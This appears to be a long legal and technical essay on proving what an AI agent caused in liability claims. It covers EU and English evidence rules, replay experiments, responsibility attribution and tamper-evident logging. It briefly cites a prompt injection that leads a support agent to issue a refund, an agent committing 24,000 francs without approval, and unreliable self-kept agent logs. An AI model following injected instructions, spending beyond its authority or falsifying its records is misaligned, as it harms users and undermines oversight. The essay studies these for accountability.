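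Under Article 10(2)(a), a court must presume a defect if the defendant fails to disclose evidence that Article 9 requires. The directive does not expressly address evidence that no longer exists. On a literal reading, the developer in Case A has not failed to disclose anything, because Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal". The argument against this reading is that it would let a company avoid the presumption by deleting everything early, making Article 9 of little use for injuries that take years to appear. No court has ruled on this yet. The literal reading will probably prevail where a company deleted its logs on a routine schedule before it had any reason to expect a claim, but a company that deletes them after a patient has sued is in a much weaker position.

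Under Article 10(2)(b), a product is presumed defective if it breaches a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage. Under the recitals, this includes a product that lacks the means to log its operation where the law requires such means. This wording concerns the product's ability to keep logs. In Case A, the agent did produce logs and a company then deleted them, which is hard to describe as a fault in the product.

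The EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems also comes too late to help the patients. It is among the rules postponed to December 2027 or, for some AI built into regulated products, to August 2028, according to Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026). An agent that postponed a scan in March 2027 without logging it therefore did not breach the duty, even if appointment booking counts as high-risk.

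Under Article 10(2)(c), the court presumes a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the damage during foreseeable use. The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes. The presumption could help a warehouse worker if an agent drove a forklift into a wall beside him. It does little for Case A's patients, because a single postponed appointment looks like an ordinary hospital delay. A patient would also have to prove that the malfunction caused her damage before the presumption applied, which she cannot do.

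She may not need a presumption of defect, however. If the booking system shows that the agent postponed 10,000 scans against doctors' instructions, a court could easily find that the agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect. Causation is harder for her to prove.

### When the court presumes causation

Once a claimant has established a defect, Article 10(3) requires the court to presume causation if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question". Under the recitals, courts should judge this mainly from similar cases. Although few courts have seen a case about a faulty agent, many have seen one about a late scan, where patients typically complain of late-stage cancer. The patients therefore have a good argument that the court must presume causation for all 150 of them, including the 100 who would have been ill anyway.

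Article 10(5) lets the developer rebut the presumption. The developer would argue that two thirds of these patients would have had late-stage cancer even if they had been scanned on time. The article does not specify how convincing the rebuttal must be, and the standard varies by country. In Ireland, where courts use the balance of probabilities, a 67 per cent chance that the agent made no difference should be enough. In Germany, a party rebutting a legal presumption must normally convince the judge that the opposite is true, and 67 per cent falls well short of that.

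| Late-stage cancers found (100 expected) | Harm done | Developer pays if 51% rebuts the presumption | Developer pays if it must convince the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 million | €0 | €45 million |
| 250 | €45 million | €75 million | €75 million |

If there are 150 cancers, an Irish court might order the developer to pay nothing, while a German court might make it pay for three times the harm it caused. The German court could avoid that result by deciding that late-stage cancer is not "typically consistent" with a fault that explains only a third of the cases. The Court of Justice will probably have to settle what "typically consistent" requires.

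Article 10(4) applies when claimants still face excessive difficulties in proving their case, "in particular due to technical or scientific complexity", after the defendant has disclosed its evidence. If such a claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. The recitals list machine learning as one source of complexity. Under the recitals, the claimant must argue that the difficulties exist but does not have to prove them or explain how the AI system works internally.

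Defects in agents can be especially difficult to prove. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Duffourc on Liability for Product Behavior*, 2026), Mindy Duffourc of Maastricht University argues that AI-driven products frustrate the usual test because they exhibit "behavior" rather than static conditions. An expert can examine a cracked brake disc years after a crash, but may find nothing broken in an agent that books 999 scans correctly and postpones the next. Missing logs could also count as an excessive difficulty, since the words "in particular" imply that complexity is not the only ground.

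The requirement of likelihood is a bigger obstacle in Case A. If "likely" means more likely than not, a patient with a one-third chance fails. Where doctors found 250 cancers, each patient has a 60 per cent chance, and Article 10(4) could help German claimants who would otherwise lose because the judge was not convinced. In Ireland, though, a claimant who can show 60 per cent wins without any presumption. This is a reason to think that "likely" means less than 51 per cent, because otherwise the provision would add nothing in countries like Ireland. But reading it to include one third would take the word far from its ordinary meaning.

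None of these presumptions applies to agents released before 9 December 2026. Under the 1985 directive, judges can still draw inferences from the facts of a case. In *W v Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man developed multiple sclerosis after a hepatitis B vaccination, and medical research had neither established nor ruled out a link. The Court of Justice allowed French judges to infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the short interval before his symptoms and the absence of the disease in his family. But it did not allow a rule that certain facts always prove causation, because the directive puts the burden of proof on the claimant.

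### American penalties for lost data

American federal courts can penalise a party that loses electronic evidence under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. The rule applies only if the party should have kept the information for a current or expected lawsuit, the party failed to take reasonable steps to preserve it, and it cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side, the judge may order measures to repair that harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss. The judge must find that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the evidence before telling the jury to presume that the lost data was unfavourable to that party, or deciding the whole case against it.

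In 2023, a federal judge in San Francisco applied this rule to Google in a lawsuit over its Play Store. Google employees' internal chats disappeared after 24 hours unless someone turned the history on, and the company left that choice to individual employees after the litigation began. The judge found that Google had failed to preserve the chats and let the jury infer that the missing ones would have hurt Google's case.

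The hospital in Case A, by contrast, deleted all its logs after six months, years before the first patient fell ill, so Rule 37(e) would not apply. If the hospital discovered the fault in April 2028, it should expect lawsuits from then on and would have to stop deleting them, but logs from before October 2027 would already be gone.

A statute that required companies to keep logs might not change this. The committee that drafted the current Rule 37(e) noted that a party with a separate legal duty to keep records does not necessarily have a duty to preserve them for a particular lawsuit. A legislature that wants the deletion of logs to affect the patient's case should say so in the statute.

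The rule can also hurt claimants. In Case B, the company may hold the record of the instructions it gave its coding agent in 2027. If it finds the flaw, plans to sue the developer, and lets that record expire, it risks a penalty. The company has one advantage over Case A's patients, because software teams usually keep a permanent history of code changes. The faulty change will probably still be in that history in 2031, even if nothing shows why the agent made it.

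### Missing hospital files

In *Public Health Trust of Dade County v Valcin* (1987), a woman had a ruptured ectopic pregnancy after a sterilisation operation, and the Miami hospital could not produce an adequate report of the operation. The Florida Supreme Court held that if a hospital lacks records the law requires, and the gap prevents the patient from making out her case, the hospital must prove that it was not negligent. Unlike Rule 37(e), this shift in the burden of proof applies regardless of the hospital's intentions or whether anyone expected a lawsuit.

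*Valcin* applies well to an agent's log, but only where the law requires someone to keep the log. It also helps only with proving negligence, so a Florida patient in Case A would still have to prove that the postponed scan had made a difference to her cancer.

German law goes further against hospitals. Under section 630h of the Civil Code, a court presumes that a doctor did not take an important medical step if the patient's file does not record it or if the doctor failed to keep the file for the required time. This adds little in Case A, where everyone agrees the scans were late. But under the same section, a court also presumes that failure to carry out a necessary test in time caused the harm, if the test would probably have shown something no competent doctor could have ignored.

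A patient whose tumour would have been visible in 2027 could meet that condition if the court treats a scheduling error as a failure to test. The hospital would then have to disprove causation, which it could hardly do with statistics that leave a one-third chance that the delay caused the harm. In Germany, the patient may therefore find it easier to win against the hospital than against the developer. German courts developed this presumption, which is unrelated to the missing logs, because careless treatment often makes it impossible to find out what proper treatment would have achieved.

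### Benevolence in England

In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), the widow of a man who had worked on the company's ships sued over his damaged hearing. The company should have measured the noise on board but never did, and the trial judge dismissed the claim for lack of proof that the noise was excessive. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision, holding that if a defendant's breach of duty has made the facts hard to prove, a court should judge the claimant's evidence benevolently and the defendant's evidence critically.

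The idea dates back at least to *Armory v Delamirie* (1722), in which a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones and would not give them back. The judge told the jury to assume that the stones were of the finest quality that would fit the setting, unless the goldsmith produced them.

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce would apply *Keefe* to AI. Mandagere gives two of its examples: a developer who failed to make sure that an AI application recorded certain inputs, and a professional who failed to write down a decision about whether an output was reliable. The Taskforce also points out that experts can sometimes fill a gap in the records by experiment. In Case A, engineers could run a preserved copy of the 2027 agent on reconstructed bookings and see how often it postponed a scan like the patient's. If it did so every time, she would have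 little need for the court to judge her evidence benevolently.

*Keefe* requires a breach, so the patient must show that someone should have kept the log. A reasonable hospital might well record why it postponed a cancer scan, but it is harder to say that a reasonable developer in 2027 would have kept such records for five years. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes that the standard of care for agents include keeping logs detailed enough for a later investigation. If courts accepted that standard, a developer whose agent kept no such log would be in the same position as the shipping company in *Keefe*, which never measured the noise.

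Courts' benevolence toward claimants when records are missing also has limits. In *Mackenzie v Alcoa* (2019), a former factory worker sued over hearing loss that he blamed on noise in the 1960s and 1970s, and his employer could produce no noise surveys. The Court of Appeal held that the missing surveys did not oblige the trial judge to find for him, because an engineer had estimated the noise and the estimate did not support his claim.

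The principle can still change outcomes in Case A. If the risk tripled for patients who waited more than a year, as in the earlier example, the length of a patient's wait can decide her case. If only the deleted log showed how long she waited, a judge could accept her own recollection of a fourteen-month delay, which would raise her probability of causation from 33 to 67 per cent. But all 150 patients would benefit from remembering a long delay, so judges would have to test their recollections against any surviving letters and calendars.

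### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have covered people whom the Product Liability Directive leaves out, such as someone suing a bank whose AI agent had carelessly refused them a mortgage. It would have applied both to companies that build AI and to companies that use it.

The proposal let courts order companies to disclose and preserve evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a defendant disobeyed, the court would presume that it had broken the relevant duty of care. The court would also presume that the defendant's fault had caused the AI's output if the claimant proved (or the court presumed) that the defendant had broken a duty meant to prevent the damage, that this breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output had led to the damage. For systems that were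 not high-risk, this second presumption would apply only if the court decided that causation would otherwise be excessively difficult for the claimant to prove.

This presumption would have shortened the long series of hypothetical events that a negligence claimant has to prove. If Case A's developer had skipped a required test, the patient would not have had to prove that the test would have exposed the fault or that the developer would then have fixed it. She would still have had to prove that the postponed scan led to her late-stage cancer, because the presumption covered events only up to the agent's decision.

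The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Businesses had argued that the AI Act and the new Product Liability Directive were enough. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, objected. Because the proposal was withdrawn, negligence claims over AI in the European Union still depend on each country's rules of evidence. This matters most for people with purely financial losses, who cannot use the presumptions in Article 10.

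### The English proposals

English product liability law has no equivalent of Article 10. The Law Commission observes that the few reported cases suggest claimants may have significant difficulty proving both defect and causation, particularly where the technology is complex. For example, in the Scottish appeal *Hastings v Finsbury Orthopaedics* (2022), a patient tried to prove that his metal hip was defective by relying on doctors' concerns, official alerts and the maker's withdrawal of the product. He lost in the UK Supreme Court because better statistics that appeared later did not support those concerns.

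The Commission's October 2026 consultation provisionally proposes a rebuttable presumption of defect, and a "risk-sharing mechanism" for cases with exceptional evidential difficulties. The presumption would matter for agents only if Parliament also accepted the proposal to treat software as a product. Clyde & Co reports that, in the Taskforce's view, the present Act may cover a smart fridge with AI inside but probably does not cover a stand-alone AI system.

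The Commission's list of key proposals does not include a presumption of causation, which Case A's patients need most. Risk-sharing might help them, depending on how Parliament designed it. If it worked like proportional liability, each of the 150 patients would receive €100,000. If it only divided the cost of expert evidence, they would still lose. The choice matters because a presumption leads to full compensation or none, and neither result fits a one-third chance well.

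### The case against presumptions

Two objections to presumptions carry particular weight for agents.

Presumptions in favour of injured people may penalise companies for using complex technology even when it is safer. Suppose that a simple scheduler with fixed rules wrongly postpones 30 scans in a million, while a learning agent wrongly postpones 10. A patient injured by the learning agent could ask for a presumption because of the agent's complexity, but a patient injured by the simple scheduler probably could not. This looks unfair to the learning agent's developer, but the patient injured by the simple scheduler needs less help because an expert can read the fixed rules and find the mistake. The presumption mostly makes up for a difficulty that the learning agent's developer created, and that developer should still face fewer claims because its agent is safer.

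The other objection is that a company may be unable to disprove causation after many years, and its right to rebut would then be of little use. By 2034, the engineers who built Case A's agent may have left, and the hospital may have replaced its booking system. Even a developer with every log could not show how one patient's tumour would have grown if doctors had scanned her on time.

This objection is strong when applied to the tumour but much weaker when applied to the software. The developer could have recorded which version was running and why it postponed the scan, and a company with a good log can use it to clear itself. So when a company lacks a log it should have kept, a court can fairly presume against it whatever the log might reasonably have shown. *Keefe* and *Valcin* roughly follow this principle, but Articles 10(3) and 10(4) do not, because the presumptions they create can also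 cover facts that no log would have contained. A judge applying the principle to Case A could presume that a faulty version of the agent postponed the patient's scan, but the chance that the delay made her cancer worse would still be one third.

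## What must a log contain to show what an agent caused?

Suppose Case A's hospital had kept every log. The entries for one patient might show that the agent read her notes one morning in March 2027, rated her follow-up as routine, and moved her scan to November. Establishing but-for causation also requires showing what would have happened without the fault, which no log entry describes.

Some legal questions can be answered from the record of events alone. Yao, who proposes making the log the main evidence in cases about agents, discusses a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs for a sponsorship. A transcript can show that he never approved the payment, but it can't show whether a better-designed agent would have asked him first.

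Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that someone reading a transcript cannot distinguish a step that caused the failure from one that merely occurred alongside it. Language models have also been bad at finding the cause this way. On Who&When, a collection of failed agent runs with the decisive error marked, the best early method identified about 14 per cent of steps correctly. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, reached 34 per cent at best when they repeated the test with an open model, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that models still perform poorly. A stronger model would probably do better, but it would still have to guess what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

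### Re-running an agent with one step changed

Engineers can instead run an experiment. They restore the agent to its state just before a certain step, change one thing, let it continue, and compare the outcomes. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The payment step only carries out the decision made in the step before, so an engineer who blamed the payment would fix the wrong step.

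At a given step, Shah's software can sample the agent's action again from the same model, force a different action, replace a tool's output, edit the history the agent sees, or switch to another model from then on. Because model outputs are partly random, it repeats each experiment many times and reports how often the outcome was bad. *CausalFlow* (2026) instead uses a language model to propose a corrected version of one step, then re-runs everything after it.

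A court should care which of these changes an expert made. Resampling a step measures how much the outcome depended on chance at that step. A negligence claim depends on what would have happened if the developer had taken care, and the closest experiment is to run a repaired version of the agent. If Case A's fault made the agent postpone every scan of a certain type, resampling the decision would produce the same postponement every time, and the measured effect would be zero even though the fault caused every postponement. Mahale warns that such a zero is "the absence of a measurement". The repaired version should differ from the faulty one only in the repair, since a later release may contain dozens of other changes.

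### What a faithful replay needs

Engineers need the prompts, including the standing instructions from the developer and the hospital. They also need the exact model version, its settings, everything the tools returned, and the random numbers that determined the model's choices.

Even then, the same prompt can produce different text. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains that servers process several users' requests in one batch, and that the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. This slightly changes the rounding, which can change a word. Mahale cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab in which running one prompt 1,000 times, with the randomness setting at zero, produced 80 different answers. Software that makes the arithmetic independent of batch size reduced the 80 to one. Du and Chen also run their replays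 one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because they consider that software insufficient for an exact match. A company that runs its own copy of a model can take these precautions, but a customer of someone else's hosted model usually cannot.

A replay can also look faithful when it is not. Pakhomov and Nijkamp of Salesforce saved 24 states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times. They used a fixed program in place of a language model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 per cent of the time. The saved states left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When the researchers restored that position too, all 24 matched the original run.

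None of these differences changed the final result of the task, so their practical importance is unclear. But an expert who compared the copies only with one another would have told the court that the replay was faithful. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who relies on a replay to first re-run the original unchanged and report how often the re-run matches it. They found no existing method, including Shah's, that reports such a measurement. A judge could reasonably require this measurement before admitting the evidence.

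Tools cause a separate problem, because a replay must not cancel real appointments and so has to use the tools' recorded responses. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes a system that packs an agent run into a sealed file for later replay. The file supplied every model response in all ten test scenarios, but only two of ten tasks involving tools ran to the end, because the system could not yet supply the tools' recorded responses. A recorded response is also missing whenever the changed agent makes a request that the original agent did not. If the repaired agent in Case A opens a referral letter that the faulty one ignored, the faulty run's log contains no copy of the letter, so the replay needs a copy that someone kept of the letter as it stood in March 2027.

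For most patients, it is enough to show that a repaired agent keeps the appointment in nearly every run. This does not require an exact replay with the original random numbers. Those numbers matter when the parties dispute which step of a single run made the difference, for instance because different companies supplied the steps.

### Mahale's four-step example

Mahale shows how easily an expert could get that question wrong. He constructs a chain of four steps, each of which produces a 0 or a 1:

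- The first idle step is a coin flip that affects nothing.
- The retrieval, which stands for looking something up, is a coin flip that matters.
- The second idle step is another coin flip that affects nothing.
- The executing step copies the retrieval with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise does the opposite.

The outcome is y = w × retrieval + (1 − w) × execution, with w = 0.5. The executing step copies the retrieval if its random number, between 0 and 1, is below 0.9, so the retrieval affects the outcome both directly and through the executing step. In the run that Mahale examines, the number was 0.770, so the executing step copied the retrieval. The steps produced 0, 1, 1 and 1, which gave y = 1.

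Each of Mahale's measures resamples one step and subtracts the actual outcome from the new average outcome. The measures differ in how later steps run. For the total effect with fresh randomness, which Shah measures, every later step draws new random numbers. For the total effect with fixed randomness, later steps react to the change but reuse their original random numbers. For the direct effect, later steps repeat their original actions. Subtracting the direct effect from the total effect with fixed randomness gives the part of the effect that passed through later steps.

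| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, fixed randomness | Direct effect | Through later steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First idle step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Second idle step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Executing step | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

If the retrieval step draws again, it is equally likely to produce 0 or 1. With fixed randomness, the executing step still copies that value, so y is 0 or 1 and averages 0.5, which is 0.5 below the actual outcome of 1. To measure the direct effect, we hold the executing step at 1, so y is 0.5 or 1 and averages 0.75, which is 0.25 below the actual outcome.

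The first idle step has no influence, yet it also scores −0.50 with fresh randomness. Redrawing it also redraws every later step, including the retrieval, and that alone lowers the average outcome to 0.5. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so repeating the experiment more often doesn't help distinguish the two steps. In Case A, a step that looked up the hospital's opening hours could appear just as responsible as the step that misread the referral. If the randomness is held fixed, the later steps do exactly what they did before, and the idle step scores zero.

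This fix can also fail when the executing step does the opposite of the retrieval, as it did in 9.7 per cent of 20,000 simulated runs. One of them is then 1 and the other 0, so y is 0.5 whatever the retrieval produces. The retrieval's total effect is therefore exactly zero, although its direct effect is 0.25 in size. The two paths cancel exactly only when they have equal weight, and they never did so at the other values of w that Mahale tried.

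A lawyer may find this zero less troubling than Mahale does, because the but-for test concerns the outcome, and with the same luck that run would have had the same outcome whatever the retrieval produced. But the zero doesn't show that the retrieval was working properly, since the same step could injure the next patient.

Shah knew that fresh randomness makes idle steps look important, so he blames the latest step at which resampling still measurably changes the outcome. On 60 runs of Mahale's chain, Shah's rule selected the executing step every time. Mahale's measure, which holds randomness fixed, found the largest effect at the retrieval step in 52 runs and agreed with Shah's rule in the other 8. Shah's rule finds the point at which the outcome became inevitable, while Mahale's measure finds the step whose action made the difference, so Mahale does not call Shah's rule wrong.

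If one company had supplied the retrieval tool and another the booking tool, each could hire an honest expert who blamed the other. A court would not have to choose between them, because both steps can be but-for causes of the same injury, but it would need to know which question each expert answered.

All of this rests on a constructed example. Real agents take many more steps, and their choices are not coin flips. Mahale published a design for testing whether commercial monitoring tools identify the steps that cause an agent's decisions, but did not run the test because he had no access to a suitable live system.

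Fixing the randomness is also harder with a language model, which picks each token (a word or part of a word) by matching a random number against a list of probabilities. After a change, the probabilities shift and the same number may pick a different token. In Mahale's simulations with a moderate shift, reusing the number gave the same token between 0.4 and 63 per cent of the time, and it worked very poorly for vocabularies as large as those of real models. A method that uses both the old and new lists gave the same token 82 per cent of the time in every case. He has not tried either method on a real model.

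### Twelve things to record

Mahale's appendix turns the needs of these measures into a specification for logs.

| | What to record or keep | Why |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | An identifier for the run, the order of the steps, and whose output each step used | Nobody can otherwise hold the earlier steps fixed |
| R2 | The type of each step, such as model call or retrieval | Some steps are unsafe to draw again |
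| R3 | The inputs and outputs of every step | The changed run needs an original for comparison |
| R4 | A fixed rule for scoring the outcome, without using a model | A model's judgment would add its own noise |
| R5 | The key that generates each random number, independent of the agent's text | The changed run would otherwise have different luck |
| R6 | The probabilities from which the model chose | The better matching method needs them |
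| R7 | Versions of the model, software and chips, and whether batching affects the output | Differences may come from the machine, not the agent |
| R8 | Which tools are safe to run again | A replay could otherwise do real harm |
| R9 | The outside data each tool read, and when | Newer data would make the comparison meaningless |
| R10 | The run's records, for as long as the technical documentation | The records would otherwise expire first |
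| R11 | One company responsible for the whole record, or a shared identifier and a list of who holds what | Nobody could otherwise reassemble a run that crosses companies |
| R12 | Whether each effect is positive or negative, and how often a ratio of effects is undefined | A ratio alone can mislead |

Half of these change what a company records but not how much. R3 and R9 need more storage as use grows. R6 is the most expensive, but leaving it out only makes some estimates less precise. R5 costs nothing if developers include it in the design, but they can't add it afterwards, so Mahale considers it the most important to adopt early. No company has yet tried to follow the specification.

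The patients in Case A would rank the list differently, because they mainly need to compare the faulty agent with a repaired one over many runs. That comparison depends on the inputs (R3), the versions (R7) and the outside data (R9). A legislature that finds the whole list too costly could start with those three.

### Dividing responsibility among several agents

Changing one step at a time works badly when the harm requires two failures, because each failure looks fully responsible. Shah therefore adds the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages how much each step contributes across all combinations of the others. In a constructed case of this kind, the two failed steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step scored almost zero.

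Du and Chen's Audita is a more ambitious system for groups of agents. Every agent signs its messages and lists the earlier messages it acted on, and the system seals these in a shared record. After an accident, Audita first discards commands that never took effect. It then looks for the smallest set of messages that, if changed, would have averted the harm, and confirms the answer by replay. An agent's degree of responsibility is one divided by the total number of messages in that set and any others that the test has to hold fixed. Finally, Audita checks whether the agent broke a duty registered for it in advance.

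The main test used teams of language-model agents solving school mathematics problems. Each team had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. Du and Chen planted faults in three sets of 480 cases and measured how far each method's estimates were from the true degrees of responsibility, with zero as a perfect score.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
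| Language model reading the transcript | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers to the problems | 0.170 |
| Audita, without them | 0.159 |

In at least 95 per cent of the harmful cases, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, so any method that names a single culprit would be partly wrong in those cases. Audita scored zero, the best possible score, on CulpaBench, a set of more than 1,000 simulated robot accidents modelled on 42 public accident records. CulpaBench defines responsibility in the same way as Audita, which makes the score less impressive.

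A more revealing test used 300 accidents for which nobody was to blame. The language model, Qwen2.5-72B, named a culprit in every run, even though the prompt allowed it to answer "none", while Audita never named one. Qwen2.5-72B is well behind the best models of 2026, but the result is still a reason not to ask a chatbot who was at fault.

Audita's degrees can't serve as shares of the damages because they need not add up to one. In the earlier example, any ten of the twelve factories release enough waste to kill the fish, so three would have had to stop for the fish to survive. Each factory's degree is therefore one third, and the twelve degrees add up to four. A court could use the degrees as evidence that a factory mattered, but would have to divide the damages in some other way.

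The results also depend on being able to re-run the agents. On 184 transcripts that could not be re-run, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent 41 per cent of the time, compared with 41 to 51 per cent for language models reading the same transcripts. Audita also assumes that agents influence one another only through recorded messages. When Du and Chen moved 31 per cent of the coordination off the record, Audita missed some responsibility but did not blame any innocent agent. When they changed only the registered duties, the finding of fault changed in 70 per cent of cases. Courts would still have to decide what care the law required.

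Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, start from the companies behind the agents. By provenance they mean a record that traces a harm back through the components to whoever built or ran them. They define a party's causal contribution as

contribution = P(harm in the actual run) − P(harm if that party's decisions are neutralised)

A party bears responsibility only if it could also have foreseen the harm. The results go into what the paper calls a responsibility tensor, a table with entries for every party, harm and standard of judgment, such as law or professional practice. To fill it, developers would document how components depend on each other, engineers would record each run, deployers would agree on duties in advance, and someone would monitor effects across all users.

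In Case A, the developer's contribution for each patient would be 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5 percentage points, which is the added risk before anyone falls ill. The definition is sound, but for a patient who already has late-stage cancer, a court would have to convert this figure into the one-third chance that the fault caused her illness.

Hu and colleagues also tested a monitor that reads an agent's steps as they happen and estimates the risk of failure. It beat random guessing on four benchmarks of web browsing, customer service and other computer tasks. In the browsing tests, it gave a risk score of 0.510 to a search query that did not fit the task, 0.434 to leaving for an outside search engine, and 0.038 to a well-aimed search. They attribute the first of these steps to the developer of the search skill and the second to the platform operator.

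These attributions go further than the evidence. The monitor learned which steps tend to come shortly before failure, but nobody re-ran the agent without those steps to see whether it would still fail. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe the same mistake. An agent might turn to an outside search engine because its task is already going badly. The monitor could still help prevent harm, since it could have stopped an agent before the agent postponed a scan.

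Harm that builds up gradually is a problem for both papers. Audita excludes it unless the harm occurs at a particular moment. Hu and colleagues say that finding it requires records from the whole population, because no single interaction looks wrong. Case A is partly like this, since each postponed scan looks like an ordinary delay and the fault is visible only across all 10,000.

### Proving that nobody altered the log

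The owner of a log that may decide a lawsuit has a reason to edit it. Engineers can make edits detectable with a hash, a short fingerprint that is calculated from data and changes if anyone alters that data. In a hash chain, every entry includes the fingerprint of the entry before it, so changing one entry breaks all the later links. A Merkle tree combines fingerprints in pairs until only one remains, which lets someone prove that an entry belongs to a log without showing the rest. A hospital could use one to prove that a patient's entry was genuine without revealing anyone else's. According to *Right to History* (2026), the computer scientists Crosby and Wallach showed that a log of 80 million events needs only 3 kilobytes of proof.

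A company that holds the whole chain can still rewrite it from the beginning. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when the operator alone keeps the log, everyone else has to trust the operator. It proposes depositing the fingerprints outside the company, for example on a blockchain. A time-stamping service or a court registry could serve the same purpose. If the hospital had deposited a fingerprint every night in 2027, it could not produce a different log for that year in 2034 without detection.

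None of this proves that the log is complete. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system with fingerprints and outside deposits, but expressly does not guarantee that every event reaches the recorder. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites an experiment that tested logs against 28 omissions and fabrications. A hash chain on the log kept by the agent's own software caught none of them, while a log kept outside that software caught all 28. Signatures have a similar limit. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds the signing key can sign a false record, and that no later check will reveal it.

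Zhao's remedy is a second record kept outside the agent's control, for example by a mail server that logs every message it delivers. An auditor then checks that every entry in each record has a match in the other. This is not yet normal practice. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen frameworks for running agents and found that in all of them, only the software driving the agent wrote the record. Given that record alone, the best reader noticed only half of the researchers' alterations.

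In Case A the second record already exists, because the hospital's booking system logs changes to appointments. If the booking system shows 10,000 postponed scans and the agent's log shows 9,400, the patients know that either the agent's log is missing 600 entries or someone else moved those scans. They can't learn from the comparison why those 600 scans were moved.

### What delay does to a replay

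By 2034 the developer may have retired the model that ran Case A's agent. R7 would have preserved the model's name and version, but not the model itself. If nobody kept a working copy, experts could read even a perfect log but couldn't rerun the model on the logged inputs. They could test a later model on those inputs, but it might make different mistakes.

The machines will have changed too. Mahale notes that an exact replay is not possible after a change of chip or software framework, so an expert in 2034 would have to find hardware from 2027 or accept approximate results. To check the new setup, the expert can first run the preserved faulty agent on it. If the agent postpones nearly all the scans that it postponed in 2027, the setup is probably good enough for testing the repaired version.

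Outside services are harder to preserve because they belong to other people. A tool that looked up a patient's history in 2027 will return seven more years of it in 2034, including the cancer diagnosis. If the log did not save the original result, a repaired agent might keep the appointment only because the history now includes that diagnosis.

Files also become unreadable. Hospitals encrypt medical data, and nobody can read an encrypted log if the key is lost when a supplier closes. A signature from 2027 may prove little once computers can forge that type of signature, so an archivist has to reseal old records with a stronger method while the old one is still secure. Logs can also be lost by accident. In Zhao's invented case study, a company loses one hour of a server's log when it moves its storage, and nobody can then tell whether a person had approved an email. Zhao would record the answer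 as undecidable, but a court has to decide for one side.

### What a perfect log would settle in Cases A and B

Suppose that complete, sealed logs from 2027 survive in both cases, along with working copies of the agents.

| Question | Would the log settle it? |
|---|---|
| **Case A:** Did the agent or a clerk postpone the scan? | Yes |
| Which version was running, and what had it read? | Yes |
| Would a repaired agent have kept the appointment? | Yes, by replay, with a small margin of error |
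| Should a careful developer have found the fault in 2027? | Only partly; test results and complaints matter more |
| Would the patient have attended, and would the radiologist have seen the tumour? | No |
| Would an earlier scan have prevented late-stage cancer? | No |
| **Case B:** Did the agent write the flawed code, and on what instructions? | Yes |
| Would a repaired agent have written safe code? | Yes, by replay |
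| Did the attacker use this flaw in 2031? | No; the answer lies in the company's network records |
| Would the attacker have got in another way? | No |

Case B can be answered more fully because more of its causal chain is software. If the company also kept a copy of the payroll system from 2031, security engineers could repair the flaw in the copy and repeat the attack. If the repeated attack failed, that would be good evidence that the flaw had let the attacker in, but it would not show whether a determined attacker would have looked for another flaw.

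In Case A, replay can remove nearly all doubt about the software, but it can't reproduce the growth of a tumour. We can only estimate from statistics how likely it is that a scan in March 2027 would have kept a patient's cancer from reaching a late stage.

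## Should the law require agents' logs to be kept for years?

Complete logs from 2027 would settle most questions about what the software did in Cases A and B, but no law guarantees that those logs will exist. The closest is the EU AI Act, which requires companies to keep the logs of some AI systems for at least six months, but that requirement does not apply yet.

### What the EU AI Act requires

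The Act's logging duties cover only high-risk AI systems. *Article 12* (European Commission) requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system after its release and during use. Article 12 does not mention compensation claims. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. Those logs must show, for example, when each use began and ended and who verified a match. The developer of an agent that dispatches ambulances can largely decide which details to log.

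Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the developer to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on deployers. Both articles cover only logs under the company's own control, so when three companies' agents contribute to one decision, each company may hold only part of the record. Article 18 requires the developer to keep the technical documentation for ten years after release, which Mahale points out is twenty times the six-month minimum for logs.

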